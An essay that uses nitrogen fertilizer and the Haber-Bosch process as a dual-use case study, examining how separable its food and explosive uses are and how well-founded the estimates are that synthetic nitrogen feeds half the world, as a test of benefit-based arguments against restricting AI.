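# Does Feeding Billions Justify Leaving a Dual-Use Technology Unrestricted? Nitrogen Fertilizer as a Test Case for AI

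## How ammonia feeds crops and arms armies, and the argument drawn from it

Ammonia is a compound of nitrogen and hydrogen. Factories have made it since 1913 using the Haber-Bosch process, named after the German chemists Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch. The process combines nitrogen from the air with hydrogen under high pressure, using an iron catalyst (a solid that speeds up a reaction without being used up). Nearly all nitrogen fertilizer starts as ammonia. So do most military explosives, because they require nitric acid, which industry makes from ammonia.

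Erisman and colleagues (2008), in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, estimate that ammonia synthesis makes the lives of around half of humanity possible. Some people conclude from such figures that no government could reasonably restrict a technology with benefits so large, and some now say the same of artificial intelligence. The strength of this argument depends largely on which manufacturing steps fertilizer and explosives share and which they don't.

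### Why crops run short of nitrogen

Nitrogen makes up 78% of the air, but crops can use almost none of it because its atoms are bound in tight pairs that rarely react with anything. Plants need reactive nitrogen, meaning forms that they and the chemical industry can use, such as ammonia or nitrate. Lightning converts some nitrogen into reactive forms, but bacteria do most of the natural conversion, especially those living in nodules on the roots of beans and other legumes, as the geographer Vaclav Smil explains in *Global Population and the Nitrogen Cycle* (1997).

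Plants build protein and DNA out of nitrogen, and they need more of it than of any other soil nutrient, according to TABLE's *Nitrogen in the Food System* (2024). Soil also loses nitrogen faster than it loses phosphorus and potassium, the other two main nutrients. In *Nitrogen* (1920), the chemist Grinnell Jones attributed this to the instability of nitrogen compounds and the large amounts that growing plants take up. Phosphorus and potassium run short less often, and miners can dig up both. Weathering rock in the field also releases some of each, but usually very little nitrogen. So nitrogen nearly always limits the harvest on intensively farmed land.

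Before the industrial age, farmers returned nitrogen to the soil with manure, human waste and crop residues, which contain so little of it that a field needs enormous quantities. They also grew legumes, sometimes just to plough them in as "green manure". In principle, these methods together can supply about 200 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a year, enough to feed up to 15 people on good land with a year-round growing season. By Smil's figures, real farming regions supported far fewer, with five or six people per hectare of arable land in early twentieth-century China and about five in the fertile parts of north-western Europe in the nineteenth century.

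Bad weather, pests and the use of land for fibres and medicines explain some of the gap, but the main problem was that nitrogen circulated in a closed loop. A farmer with no new land could get more nitrogen only by planting more green manure, and a field under green manure grows no food that year. Lentils and peas avoid that trade-off, but they yield less than cereals and are no good for bread or noodles.

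In the nineteenth century some farmers could supplement the nitrogen recycled on their farms with outside supplies. Ships brought guano, or seabird droppings, from islands off Peru and sodium nitrate from the deserts of Chile. Coke ovens and gas works produced ammonia as a by-product of heating coal. Chilean nitrate became the largest of these supplies, at about three million tons a year by 1913.

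In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes predicted disaster once the nitrate deposits ran out, but people disagreed about how long they would last. Travis (2015), in *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)*, reports estimates from two decades to more than a century, and Jones quotes a Chilean inspector who in 1913 saw no danger for 200 years. The inspector had good reason to sound confident, since his government drew about half its revenue from the nitrate duty. Still, the spread of the estimates suggests that Crookes was warning of a risk rather than predicting when the deposits would run out.

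Nitrogen linked food and weapons before synthetic ammonia existed. About two-thirds of Chile's nitrate went straight onto fields, and the rest went to industry, including makers of explosives. In 1903 the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald saw that in a war between great powers, whoever could close Chile's few nitrate harbours would leave the other side almost unable to fight. Synthetic ammonia changed how much nitrogen was available and who could get it.

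### From Haber's bench to Oppau

The reaction fits on one line:

N₂ + 3 H₂ ⇌ 2 NH₃ (ΔH = −92 kJ/mol)

One molecule of nitrogen and three of hydrogen form two of ammonia. Most of the engineering follows from two facts about this reaction: it runs both ways, so some of the ammonia is always breaking down again, and forming ammonia gives off heat.

The reaction gives off heat, so low temperatures favour ammonia, but they also make the reaction far too slow to be useful. Heating the mixture speeds up the reaction but shifts the balance back towards nitrogen and hydrogen. Haber ran into this problem in his first experiments at the technical university in Karlsruhe. With an iron catalyst at 1,000°C and ordinary pressure, he got a yield of 0.005%.

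High pressure favours ammonia, because four volumes of gas shrink to two when it forms. Haber turned to high pressures after a rival, the physical chemist Walther Nernst, disputed his results. Haber calculated that about 8% of the gas could turn into ammonia at 200 atmospheres and 600°C. Better catalysts, starting with the rare metal osmium, made the reaction fast enough to be useful at lower temperatures.

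That still left most of the gas unreacted after each pass, so Haber and his assistant Robert Le Rossignol built an apparatus to recirculate it. The apparatus cooled the gas, drew off the ammonia as a liquid and sent the rest through again. The hot outgoing gas warmed the incoming gas.

They showed it to visitors from the chemical company BASF on 2 July 1909. A bolt failed, and Bosch, who led the company's nitrogen research, had to leave before it was repaired. His colleague Alwin Mittasch stayed and saw the apparatus make liquid ammonia for about five hours. Smil (1999) recounts the quarrel at BASF over the project. The head of its laboratories was horrified by the proposed pressure of 100 atmospheres because he had just seen a vessel explode at seven. Bosch thought the steel industry could make equipment to withstand it.

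Bosch (1932), in *The development of the chemical high pressure method*, his Nobel lecture, recalled three problems that he had to solve before anyone could build a factory:

- The first was cheap gas. Hydrogen was the largest item in the cost of ammonia, and BASF settled on making it from coal and steam. Most producers now use natural gas.
- The second was the catalyst. The world's whole supply of osmium came to a few kilograms. BASF's chemists ran some 20,000 tests over the years and found that iron with small admixtures of other substances worked well, lasted and cost little.
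- The third was a vessel that would hold. The first two steel tubes burst after 80 hours, because hot hydrogen under pressure had crept into the steel, taken out its carbon and left it brittle. Bosch gave up trying to keep the hydrogen out. He put a thin lining of soft steel inside a strong outer jacket and drilled holes in the jacket, so that whatever hydrogen came through the lining could escape before it did damage.

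BASF's plant at Oppau, on the Rhine, began production on 9 September 1913 at 20 tons of ammonia a day. All of it became ammonium sulphate, a fertilizer.

This was a very small share of the world's nitrogen supply. Jones reprints a British government committee's figures for that year, some of which are estimates of capacity, not output. Cyanamide and the electric arc, in the third and fourth rows, were two earlier methods of capturing nitrogen from air.

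| Source of reactive nitrogen, 1913 | Short tons of nitrogen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chilean nitrate | 429,897 | 51% |
| By-product ammonia from coal | 319,667 | 38% |
| Calcium cyanamide | 66,138 | 8% |
| Electric arc | 18,739 | 2% |
| Haber-Bosch process | 6,614 | 1% |

Haber-Bosch, the last row of the table, won because it needed so little power. It used 0.4 kilowatt-years of electricity for each ton of nitrogen, compared with about 2 for the cyanamide process and 8.4 for the arc process, so a country without cheap hydropower could afford it. *Nitrogen (Fixed)*, a US Geological Survey summary (Brioche, 2026), puts world ammonia production in 2025 at 160 million metric tons of nitrogen. That is about 210 times the table's total, and mined nitrate now adds almost nothing.

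### Where the paths divide

The ammonia that leaves a factory is the same whether people later turn it into fertilizer or explosives.

Some ammonia becomes urea, ammonium sulphate or ammonium phosphate, or goes into the soil as plain ammonia. These are mainly farm products, and urea is the most important. Factories also oxidize ammonia to make nitric acid. According to USGS's *Nitrogen Statistics and Information*, nitric acid is the only one of the main compounds made from ammonia that farmers do not widely use as fertilizer. Manufacturers need it for ammonium nitrate and for TNT and other high explosives, and in 1920 Jones also listed celluloid, film and most dyes. Jones reviewed each class of explosive used in the First World War and concluded that every explosive of any military value needed nitric acid or a nitrate.

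Ammonium nitrate is a difficult case because farmers use it as fertilizer, mines use it for blasting, and armies filled shells with it in both world wars.

About 88% by weight of the ammonia produced in the United States in 2025 went into fertilizer. The other 12% went into explosives, plastics, synthetic fibres, resins and many other chemicals.

The proportions can change quickly, though, and Oppau is the standard example. The plant made fertilizer for its first year and a half. The German advance stalled in September 1914, leaving the army in a long war it had not stocked up for. On 1 October the chemist Emil Fischer recommended making ammonia by the Haber-Bosch process on a large scale and converting it to nitric acid. In December the British navy cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate. BASF had already been studying the conversion. In January 1915 it signed an agreement with the state for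 a large expansion, with a subsidy of six million marks, and it began producing concentrated nitric acid in May, about seven months after Fischer's recommendation.

A second and larger plant, at Leuna in central Germany, shipped its first ammonia in April 1917. Near the end of the war the two plants together made 650 tons a day, more than thirty times Oppau's output when it opened. By June 1920, when Ekstrand presented Haber with the Nobel Prize in Chemistry (*Award ceremony speech*, 1920), the same factories were supplying the vast majority of Germany's nitrogen fertilizer. In seven years the ammonia had gone from fertilizer to munitions and back to fertilizer, while the synthesis step stayed the same.

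### Dual use and separability

A dual-use technology can be used both for civilian purposes and for weapons or other serious harm. Steel, lorries and tinned food loosely fit that description, but for most such things the label is of little use to policymakers. Ammonia is more instructive because both uses depend on one difficult step. That shared step, here ammonia synthesis, is the core technology.

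A core technology may not be the only way to cause a harm. The Allies made their explosives from Chilean nitrate throughout the war. Germany's largest producer of concentrated nitric acid was the Hoechst dyeworks, which relied heavily on ammonia from cyanamide and made 375 tons a day by 1918, compared with BASF's 140. To judge what the Haber-Bosch process contributed to the war, or what a ban on it would have prevented, we have to ask what would have happened without it. Jones thought that Germany would have lost by 1916, but it would still have had some of the shells.

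Separability is how far a restriction can block the harmful use without blocking the civilian one. For ammonia, it depends on the point of control, the stage at which the restriction acts. There is almost no separability at the synthesis step, because shutting down the converter stops both uses. There is much more at the next stage, nitric acid. A limit there would not affect urea and ammonium sulphate, which are made without nitric acid, but it would affect ammonium nitrate fertilizer and dye makers. Separability is nearly complete at the finished military explosive, because TNT is not used as fertilizer.

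A restriction's effect also depends on whom it is meant for. A rule about nitric acid does little to constrain a government that owns the factories and can add the missing stage in seven months, but it may be a serious obstacle to a small group that has to buy what it needs.

Chemistry is not the only thing that can keep the two uses apart. In 1916 the US Congress voted 20 million dollars to produce reactive nitrogen "for military and fertilizer purposes", in a single sum. The General Chemical Company then offered the government its own version of the ammonia process, and the terms treated the two purposes differently. The government could use the process free of charge as long as the product served only its military needs, and would owe five dollars on every ton of nitrogen that it sold as fertilizer. The nitrogen was the same in both cases. The contract told the uses apart by asking who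 was buying and what for. (It also charged the farmers and let the army off, which is the reverse of what a modern export-control office would try to do.)

### The benefit argument

People have praised ammonia for the food it produces since the industry began. Ekstrand, speaking for the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences less than two years after the armistice, called Haber's method "of the greatest benefit to mankind". He brought up the war only to show that countries should make essential goods at home, and did not mention explosives. Smil called ammonia synthesis the most important invention of the twentieth century, ahead of aeroplanes, nuclear energy and computers, arguing that the world's population could not have grown from 1.6 billion to six billion without it.

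Neither of them goes on to say that governments should therefore leave ammonia alone. The benefit argument adds that step. Written out, it runs:

1. The civilian benefit of the technology is enormous.
2. That benefit depends on the core technology.
3. Restricting the technology would forfeit the benefit.
4. The harm that the technology does is smaller than the benefit.
5. Therefore the technology should stay unrestricted.

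This argument is better than its critics may want to admit, because its first premise is plainly true of ammonia and its second is close to true. Brioche notes that nitrogen has no substitute as a plant nutrient, and Smil found no ready replacement for ammonia synthesis and too little recyclable nitrogen to feed six billion people by traditional methods. But Brioche also lists no practical substitute for nitrogen in explosives, so armies depend on the technology too, and restricting it is a tempting way to stop them.

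The fourth premise is less secure than it sounds. Erisman and colleagues, whose "half of humanity" is among the highest estimates of the benefit, also link the process to more than a hundred million deaths in war and many kinds of environmental damage. They question how far its consequences have been beneficial on balance. A reader may well disagree, since the harms would have to outweigh billions of lives.

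Suppose that they are wrong and the fourth premise holds. The conclusion then rests on the third premise, which is ambiguous. "Restricting the technology" might mean closing every ammonia plant in the world, or it might mean asking the buyer of a truckload of ammonium nitrate for a name and address. Closing the plants would forfeit the total benefit, which is everything that would be lost if the technology vanished. Asking for a name and address would forfeit only the marginal benefit, which is the part that this one restriction takes away and could be next to nothing. The first premise is about the total benefit. Deciding on a particular restriction requires knowing the marginal benefit, which nobody can work out from the total without looking at what the restriction does.

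### When a restriction is worth having

A fairer comparison sets the effects of one restriction against each other. A restriction is worth having if the harm it prevents exceeds the benefit it removes plus its own costs:

harm prevented > benefit removed + cost of the restriction

The last term covers inspectors' wages, paperwork and delay. Each term is the difference between a future with the restriction and one without it. Harm that would happen anyway because the attacker has another supplier does not count as prevented, and a benefit that people can get from another source does not count as removed.

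The rule puts hunger, bombings and administrative costs on a single scale, which some people will reject. But the benefit argument already compares benefit with harm on one scale, so its defenders can hardly object to the rule for doing the same. Others hold that a state has a stronger duty to stop killings than to keep fertilizer cheap, and they would give more weight to preventing killings. A restriction that passes may also still be a poor choice if another would do better.

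Suppose a valley has one fertilizer factory. The fertilizer saves 1,000 people a year from starvation, and 50 people a year die in attacks by criminals who misuse it. The council could close the factory or require it to sell only to registered buyers. Registration would prevent 40 of the 50 deaths, but it would also leave a few farmers short of fertilizer, which would lead to 4 deaths, and take money from the clinic that would have saved another 6 people.

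| Measure | Deaths prevented | Lives lost through lost fertilizer | Lives lost through cost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the factory | 50 | 1,000 | 0 | −950 |
| Register buyers | 40 | 4 | 6 | +30 |

The premises about size are all true in this valley, since the benefit is twenty times the harm and depends entirely on the factory. They are decisive against closing the factory, because closure would prevent at most 50 deaths and always result in 1,000. However, the figure of 1,000 doesn't prove anything against the register.

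The total number of lives the fertilizer saves can still affect the decision. Suppose it saves 10,000 people a year instead of 1,000. If registration still leads to 4 deaths through lost fertilizer, its balance stays at +30. But if registration always loses 0.4% of the fertilizer's benefit, it now leads to 40 deaths, plus the 6 from the clinic, while preventing 40, and the council should drop it.

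Registration prevents 40 deaths, but running it offsets 6 of those, so it breaks even if it removes 34 lives' worth of benefit. That is 3.4% of the total benefit when the total is 1,000 lives and 0.34% when it is 10,000. The larger the total benefit, the smaller the share a restriction can remove and still be worth having.

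## Estimating how many people synthetic nitrogen feeds

Writers usually put ammonia's total benefit at one half, but they differ on what it is half of. Erisman and colleagues applied the figure to human lives. The World Economic Forum (2026) applies it to global food production, and according to *Self-fertilizing crops* (2025), a paper on plant biotechnology, synthetic nitrogen supports just under half of the world's food supply. Pyziur and Sawoski (2026) write that roughly half of the nitrogen atoms in the human body have passed through the Haber-Bosch process. They attribute this claim to Erisman and colleagues, who did not make it.

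One of these claims can be true while another is false. If fertilizer supplied half the world's protein and everyone was eating twice what they needed, losing it might kill nobody, provided people shared what was left. If everyone was eating barely enough, losing half the protein could kill far more than half the population. A reader therefore needs to know what each researcher counted before using the figure.

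### Tracing nitrogen from field to plate

Nitrogen is a convenient measure of food because protein is about 16% nitrogen, so multiplying a weight of nitrogen by 6.25 gives the approximate weight of protein. Smil (1999), in *Long-Range Perspectives on Inorganic Fertilizers in Global Agriculture*, followed nitrogen through the world's farms in the mid-1990s to find how much of people's protein had started out as synthetic ammonia. (Later writers usually cite a version of the calculation that Smil published in 2002.) It has three steps:

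1. Find how much of the nitrogen reaching crops is synthetic. The world's cropland received about 170 million metric tons of nitrogen a year. About 78 million tons came from fertilizer, 33 million from legumes and other organisms that fix nitrogen, 32 million from manure and crop residues, and most of the rest from the air. Dividing 78 by 170 gives 46%. Nobody knows the other flows precisely, so Smil used a range of 44% to 51%.
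2. Find how much of the nitrogen in food comes from cropland. Human food contained about 24.5 million tons of nitrogen. Some 21 million tons, or about 85%, came from crops, either directly or as meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate them. Pastures and fisheries supplied the rest.
3. Multiply the two shares. The low end is 44% × 85% = 37% and the high end is 51% × 85% = 43%, so about 40% of the world's dietary protein came from synthetic ammonia.

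The 40% estimate treats every kilogram of nitrogen that reaches a field as equally useful. But crops take up a smaller share of the nitrogen from fertilizer than of the nitrogen from legumes and organic matter, because more of the fertilizer nitrogen escapes into air and water. The estimate is therefore a little too high.

A larger error may make Smil's estimate too low. He counted manure and crop residues as a separate source, but much of their nitrogen came from fertilizer that farmers had spread earlier. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) points out that farms have so much manure to recycle today partly because farmers use synthetic nitrogen to grow animal feed. If we leave out recycled nitrogen and compare only the two main sources of new nitrogen, fertilizer's share is 78 ÷ (78 + 33), or 70%, and its share of dietary protein rises to about 60%.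 That is a rough upper figure, since some manure comes from animals on unfertilized pasture. This calculation comes closest to the claim about atoms in the body.

The first step also needs updating. According to TABLE's figures from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), synthetic fertilizer has supplied more than half of the nitrogen reaching cropland since about 1980, slightly more than Smil thought. If cropland still provides 85% of food nitrogen, fertilizer accounts for 43% of dietary protein at a 50% share of cropland nitrogen and 51% at a 60% share.

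All of these results estimate the share of an average person's protein that came from synthetic nitrogen, roughly 40% or 50%. They don't separate people who live on fertilizer from people who manage without it. Smil nevertheless opened the lecture by saying that about 40% of the world's six billion people were alive thanks to the process.

To support a claim about survival, Smil made a separate estimate for low-income countries. He excluded rich countries because much of their fertilizer went into producing more meat and milk than people needed. In low-income countries, fertilizer supplied about 55% of the nitrogen reaching fields, and crops supplied at least 92% of food protein. Multiplying these shares implies that fertilizer supplied about half of the protein people there ate. These countries had about 4.4 billion people, so fertilizer supplied as much protein as 2.2 billion of them ate,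 or roughly 40% of the world's population in 1996.

Smil described these 2.2 billion people as depending on the process for their survival. This doesn't quite follow from the arithmetic, which counts half of everyone's protein as all the protein of half the people. A real shortage would not be divided that way. If everyone in those countries lost half of a diet that was barely enough, many more than 2.2 billion people would be in danger. If governments rationed food and cut back on animal feed, the number might be lower.

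### Extending the harvests of 1900

Smil also calculated how many people the farming methods of 1900 could support on the farmland of the 1990s, an approach that doesn't require tracing nitrogen. 1900 is a good baseline because farmers then used almost no nitrogen from outside the farm. The world's crops took up about 11 million tons of nitrogen that year, while Chilean nitrate and coke-oven ammonia together supplied less than 0.4 million tons.

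In 1900, 850 million hectares of cropland supported 1,625 million people, or 1.91 people per hectare. At that rate, the 1,500 million hectares of the late 1990s would support about 2,900 million people. Smil raised this to 3,200 million to allow for food from grazing and fisheries. These people would have to eat as people did in 1900, mostly plants and generally too little. On the average diet of the 1990s, the same farming would feed only 2,400 million.

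| Diet and food sources | People supported | Share of six billion | Share left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet of 1900, without the extra for grazing and fisheries | 2,900 million | 48% | 52% |
| Diet of 1900, with grazing and fisheries | 3,200 million | 53% | 47% |
| Average diet of the 1990s | 2,400 million | 40% | 60% |

The figure of 40% appears in both calculations with opposite meanings, so one does not confirm the other. In the nitrogen calculation, 40% of protein came from fertilizer. In the harvest calculation, farmers could feed 40% of people without fertilizer, which leaves 60% dependent on it.

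The results differ because the methods measure different things. Tracing nitrogen shows where the protein in existing food came from. Assuming 1900 yields shows how many people would have enough food if farmers lost fertilizer and every other twentieth-century improvement, including better seed, irrigation, machinery and pesticides. This second method attributes the whole fall in yields to nitrogen, so its figures of 47% and 60% probably overstate what fertilizer alone contributes.

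Smil's other simplifications matter less. Smil may have counted some food twice in the allowance for grazing and fisheries, since the 1900 population of 1,625 million already included herders and people who lived on fish. Smil also assumed that the old methods would work as well on the 650 million hectares added during the century as on existing farmland. Farmers tend to use the best land first, so yields on the added land might have been lower. Correcting either point would raise the dependent share.

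### Allowing for better seed and machinery

Erisman and colleagues, in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, tried to separate the effect of nitrogen from that of other improvements in farming. They assumed that, without additional nitrogen, those improvements would have raised productivity by 20% between 1950 and 2000. On that basis, they estimated that nitrogen fertilizer fed 44% of the world's population in 2000 and 48% in 2008.

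They did not set out a formula, but their other figures allow a reconstruction. They estimate that an average hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 people in 2008. If other advances alone had raised the 1908 figure by 20%, a hectare would now support 1.9 × 1.2 = 2.28 people. That is 53% of 4.3, so the remaining 47% depend on fertilizer. More generally, if g is the gain that other advances would have brought by themselves:

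share dependent on fertilizer = 1 − 1.9 × (1 + g) ÷ 4.3

| Assumed gain from other advances (g) | People per hectare without fertilizer | Share dependent on fertilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.90 | 56% |
| 20% | 2.28 | 47% |
| 50% | 2.85 | 34% |
| 100% | 3.80 | 12% |

This reconstruction comes within a percentage point of the paper's 48%, but it is not the paper's stated method. It also comes close for 2000, when there were six billion people on 1,500 million hectares, or 4.0 people per hectare. Replacing 4.3 with 4.0 gives 43%, compared with the published 44%.

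The estimate therefore depends heavily on the 20%. Each additional ten percentage points of g lowers it by more than four points, so if other advances would have raised productivity by half, fertilizer feeds a third of the world. Erisman and colleagues present the 20% as an assumption, without evidence, and acknowledge that changes in breeding, machinery and farming methods make nitrogen's contribution hard to quantify.

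By Smil's figures, American corn received less than 8 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare in 1950 and yielded less than 2.5 tons. By the late 1990s it received 140 kilograms and yielded 8 tons. But over the same period hybrid seed spread to the whole crop, and farmers increased the phosphorus and potassium they applied more than tenfold, so the yields alone cannot show how much of the gain came from nitrogen.

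Better data would not completely settle how many people synthetic nitrogen feeds, because seed and fertilizer work together. The plant breeder Norman Borlaug, accepting the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, compared the new short-stalked wheat and rice to catalysts and chemical fertilizer to the fuel. Suppose a field yields 1 ton with old seed and no fertilizer, 1.2 tons with new seed alone, 1.5 tons with fertilizer alone and 3 tons with both. Adding fertilizer then raises the yield by 0.5 tons if the farmer has the old seed and by 1.8 tons if the farmer has the new seed. Neither figure is nitrogen's true contribution, because 1.3 tons of the harvest depend on using the new seed and fertilizer together.

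The larger figure is more relevant to deciding whether to restrict fertilizer now, because farmers who lost their fertilizer would still have their seed, and the field's yield would fall from 3 tons to 1.2. A historian explaining why harvests have grown since 1900 would have no reason to give nitrogen all the credit.

### Comparing plots with and without fertilizer

Long-term field trials help isolate fertilizer's effect on yield. Researchers grow the same crop on neighbouring plots, fertilize some and not others, and compare the yields over many seasons. Seed, weather and machinery are the same on all the plots, so the difference in yield comes from the fertilizer. The trials need to run for years because nitrogen already in the soil can keep early yields high on the unfertilized plots.

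*The contribution of commercial fertilizer nutrients to food production* (Stewart, Dibb and colleagues, 2005) drew on such trials and on national statistics. Erisman and colleagues cite it as independent support for their own estimate and say it attributes about 30–50% of the increase in crop yields to nitrogen fertilizer.

The word "increase" makes a large difference. By Erisman and colleagues' figures, a hectare fed 2.4 more people in 2008 than in 1908. If nitrogen accounts for 30–50% of that gain, it feeds 0.7 to 1.2 people per hectare, or only 17–28% of the 4.3 fed in 2008. If it accounts for 30–50% of the whole yield, the trials fit well with the other estimates. Comparing a fertilized plot with an unfertilized one gives a share of the whole yield, so that may be the better reading. But then the figure may include phosphorus and potassium, since the paper's title refers to fertilizer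 nutrients in general.

In either case the trials measure crops, so estimating how many people those crops feed requires assumptions about how much of the harvest goes to animals, how much spoils and who can afford the rest.

### Dividing fertilizer among diets

Lorenzo Rosa and Paolo Gabrielli published a newer estimate in 2023, which they summarize in *Producing nitrogen fertiliser with net-zero CO₂ emissions* in Rural 21. For each country, they took the amount of synthetic nitrogen farmers used, subtracted the nitrogen lost in the field and between harvest and consumption, and divided the remainder by the nitrogen in an average person's diet. They found that synthetic nitrogen produces food for 3.8 billion people, about half of the world's population in 2019.

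Their global averages allow a rough check. Farmers used 107 million tons of synthetic nitrogen in 2019, and about 20% of it, or 21.4 million tons, ends up feeding people. The median diet contains 84 grams of protein a day, or about 4.9 kilograms of nitrogen a year. Dividing 21.4 million tons by 4.9 kilograms per person gives 4.4 billion people. This is somewhat higher than the estimate of 3.8 billion, presumably because global averages hide the differences between countries.

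Those differences are large:

| Country | Synthetic nitrogen used a year | People fed | People fed per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 19 million tons | 646 million | 34 |
| China | 27 million tons | 530 million | 20 |
| United States | 12 million tons | 480 million | 40 |

The American figure is well above the country's population of about 330 million, so it makes sense only if it includes people abroad who eat American crops.

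The number of people "fed" also depends on how much protein each person eats. If everyone ate 50 grams a day instead of 84, which Gabrielli and Rosa give as the recommended intake, the fertilizer that now feeds 3.8 billion people would feed about 6.4 billion, without farmers producing any more food. But protein intake is rising. *Quantifying the role of nitrogen in achieving global Sustainable Development Goals* (2026) estimates that the average person's diet contained 4.3 kilograms of nitrogen a year in 2000 and 5.4 kilograms in 2022, with most of the increase coming from animal foods. A given amount of nitrogen in food therefore feeds about a fifth fewer people than it did in 2000.

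### Which estimates repeat one another

Our World in Data, probably the most widely read source on the question, notes that published estimates tend to converge on 40–50% of the world's population. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the estimates were independent, but several share data and some restate the same estimate.

| Method | What it measures | Result | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
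| Nitrogen flows, mid-1990s | Share of dietary protein | 37–43% | A global nitrogen budget |
| Low-income countries, 1996 | Protein, expressed as people | 2.2 billion | The same kind of budget |
| Harvests of 1900 | Share of people whom old methods could not feed | 47% or 60% | People per hectare in 1900 |
| Harvests adjusted for other advances, 2008 | Share of people | 48% | People per hectare in 1908 and an assumed 20% |
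| Field trials and statistics, 2005 | Share of crop yield, or of its increase | 30–50% | Yields with and without fertilizer |
| Fertilizer divided among diets, 2019 | Protein, expressed as people | 3.8 billion | National data on fertilizer, losses and diets |

Erisman and colleagues describe their figure for 2000 as consistent with Smil's 40%. But their 1.9 people per hectare in 1908 is almost exactly what Smil's figures give for 1900. If the reconstruction above is right, their estimate is very close to Smil's harvest calculation with 20% added for other advances, so it gives that calculation little independent support. However, their estimate was not derived from Smil's nitrogen budget.

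The best-known chart on the subject, Our World in Data's *World Population (without Haber-Bosch nitrogen)* (2017), adds no new evidence. The site's researchers read approximate values off a graph by Erisman and colleagues, then extended them to 2015 by assuming that about 50% of people, give or take two percentage points, relied on synthetic nitrogen. The chart is often cited for the claim that synthetic nitrogen feeds half the world, but its 2015 figure is an extrapolation.

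Recent publications mostly restate older results. *Wheat in 2025* repeats the rise from 1.9 to 4.3 people per hectare. Carnegie Science, Rosa's own institute, gives 3.8 billion people as half of the global population in *Green fertilizers could revolutionize agriculture and increase food security*. Its earlier article, *Toward net-zero emissions nitrogen fertilizers*, rounds the number up to nearly 4 billion. The 2025 and 2026 figures of just under half and roughly half of the world's food are also restatements.

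That leaves three reasonably separate bodies of evidence: nitrogen budgets, the history of people per hectare, and field trials. Gabrielli and Rosa strengthen the budget evidence because they used newer data and worked country by country. Together, the evidence makes it likely that synthetic nitrogen accounts for between two-fifths and three-fifths of the protein people eat. The claim that half of humanity would be dead without it has much weaker support, since only the harvest calculations compare the world with one that lacks fertilizer, and their estimate shifts from 56% to 34% depending on an assumption that nobody has tested.

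### What "feeds half the world" means

The phrase "feeding billions" has at least three meanings. It may mean that billions of people eat food grown with synthetic nitrogen, that they are alive because of it, or that they would starve without it.

"Fed by" describes where food comes from. If about half of the world's protein comes from synthetic nitrogen, one can say that the process feeds the equivalent of half the world's people. In the same sense, a salary that covers half of a four-person family's bills supports the equivalent of two members, though no two in particular. Most people get part of their protein from synthetic nitrogen, with a larger share in coastal China and a smaller share in much of Africa.

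The claim that billions of people are alive because of synthetic nitrogen is a claim about history. Erisman and colleagues estimate that nitrogen fertilizer supported about 27% of the world's population over the century after 1908, equivalent to around four billion births, or 42% of all births in that period. Our World in Data similarly credits Haber and Bosch with the lives of several billion people who would otherwise have died early or never been born.

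Dying early and never being born are very different outcomes. In a century without synthetic nitrogen, some people would have starved, but population would also have grown more slowly, as couples married later or had fewer children. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who never exists has lost anything. A reader who thinks not should count only the early deaths, and none of the estimates separates them out. (Strictly speaking, so different a century would have produced almost entirely different people, so hardly anyone alive today would have been born in it.)

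The historical claim also depends on what people would have used instead. Our World in Data finds legumes and manure inadequate, largely because of the same limits farmers faced before synthetic ammonia. But factories were already fixing nitrogen by the cyanamide and arc processes in 1913, and Nernst was studying the same reaction as Haber. Without Haber and Bosch, the world might still have had synthetic nitrogen, but later and at a higher price. So it is more accurate to credit the billions of lives to synthetic nitrogen in general than to Haber and Bosch.

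The benefit argument depends on how many people "would starve without" synthetic nitrogen, which is a question about the future. The share of protein that comes from fertilizer cannot answer it alone. Taking 40% away from the median diet of 84 grams of protein a day leaves 50 grams, which is about the recommended intake, so the average person would have just enough if food were shared equally. It is not, and about a billion people are already short of protein, according to Rural 21. *Sevenfold variation in global feeding capacity depends on diets, land use* (2023) estimates that farming without synthetic nitrogen could feed from about 3 to 14 billion people, depending on what they eat and how they use the land.

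The number of people fed by a fertilizer supply can differ greatly from the number who would starve without it. In March 2026, during the war in Iran, Qatar had to halt production at one of the world's largest urea plants. The World Economic Forum (2026) reported Rosa's estimate that Qatar's nitrogen fertilizer exports had been feeding nearly 43 million people in the United States, Brazil and India alone. Those people would not necessarily starve if the exports stopped. American farmers could pay more for fertilizer from elsewhere, or use less and harvest a little less. The people most likely to go hungry are those priced out of the market, and they may live in countries that never bought fertilizer from Qatar.

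## Estimating what a restriction would take away

Removing a tenth of synthetic nitrogen can reduce the food it provides by far less than a tenth, or by more if the cut falls on farmers who had little fertilizer to begin with. If synthetic nitrogen feeds 3.8 billion people, a proportional loss would be the food of 380 million. The loss would be proportional only if every kilogram of fertilizer added the same amount to the harvest and nobody changed what they grew, bought or ate in response to the cut.

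### What the last kilogram adds

Crops respond strongly to the first nitrogen they receive and weakly to the last. Once a plant has enough, something else holds it back, such as water, light or phosphorus. Imagine a maize field where the yield, in tons per hectare, depends on the kilograms of fertilizer nitrogen per hectare (N) like this:

yield = 3 + 0.046N − 0.00012N²

This is a made-up field, but real yields flatten out in much the same way.

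| Nitrogen per hectare | Yield | Added by the last 50 kg | Grain per kg of that nitrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 3.0 tons | – | – |
| 50 kg | 5.0 tons | 2.0 tons | 40 kg |
| 100 kg | 6.4 tons | 1.4 tons | 28 kg |
| 150 kg | 7.2 tons | 0.8 tons | 16 kg |
| 200 kg | 7.4 tons | 0.2 tons | 4 kg |

On this field, a farmer who cuts fertilizer from 200 kilograms to none loses its entire benefit, which is 4.4 tons per hectare, or 59% of the harvest. Cutting from 200 kilograms to 150 reduces the harvest by only 0.2 tons per hectare, less than 3%. If a quarter of the fertilizer brought a quarter of the benefit, that cut would reduce the harvest by 1.1 tons, more than five times as much.

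If a farmer who has only 50 kilograms loses the same amount, the harvest drops from 5 tons to 3, ten times the loss in the previous case. An assessor therefore needs to know which fields would get less nitrogen, as well as the total reduction.

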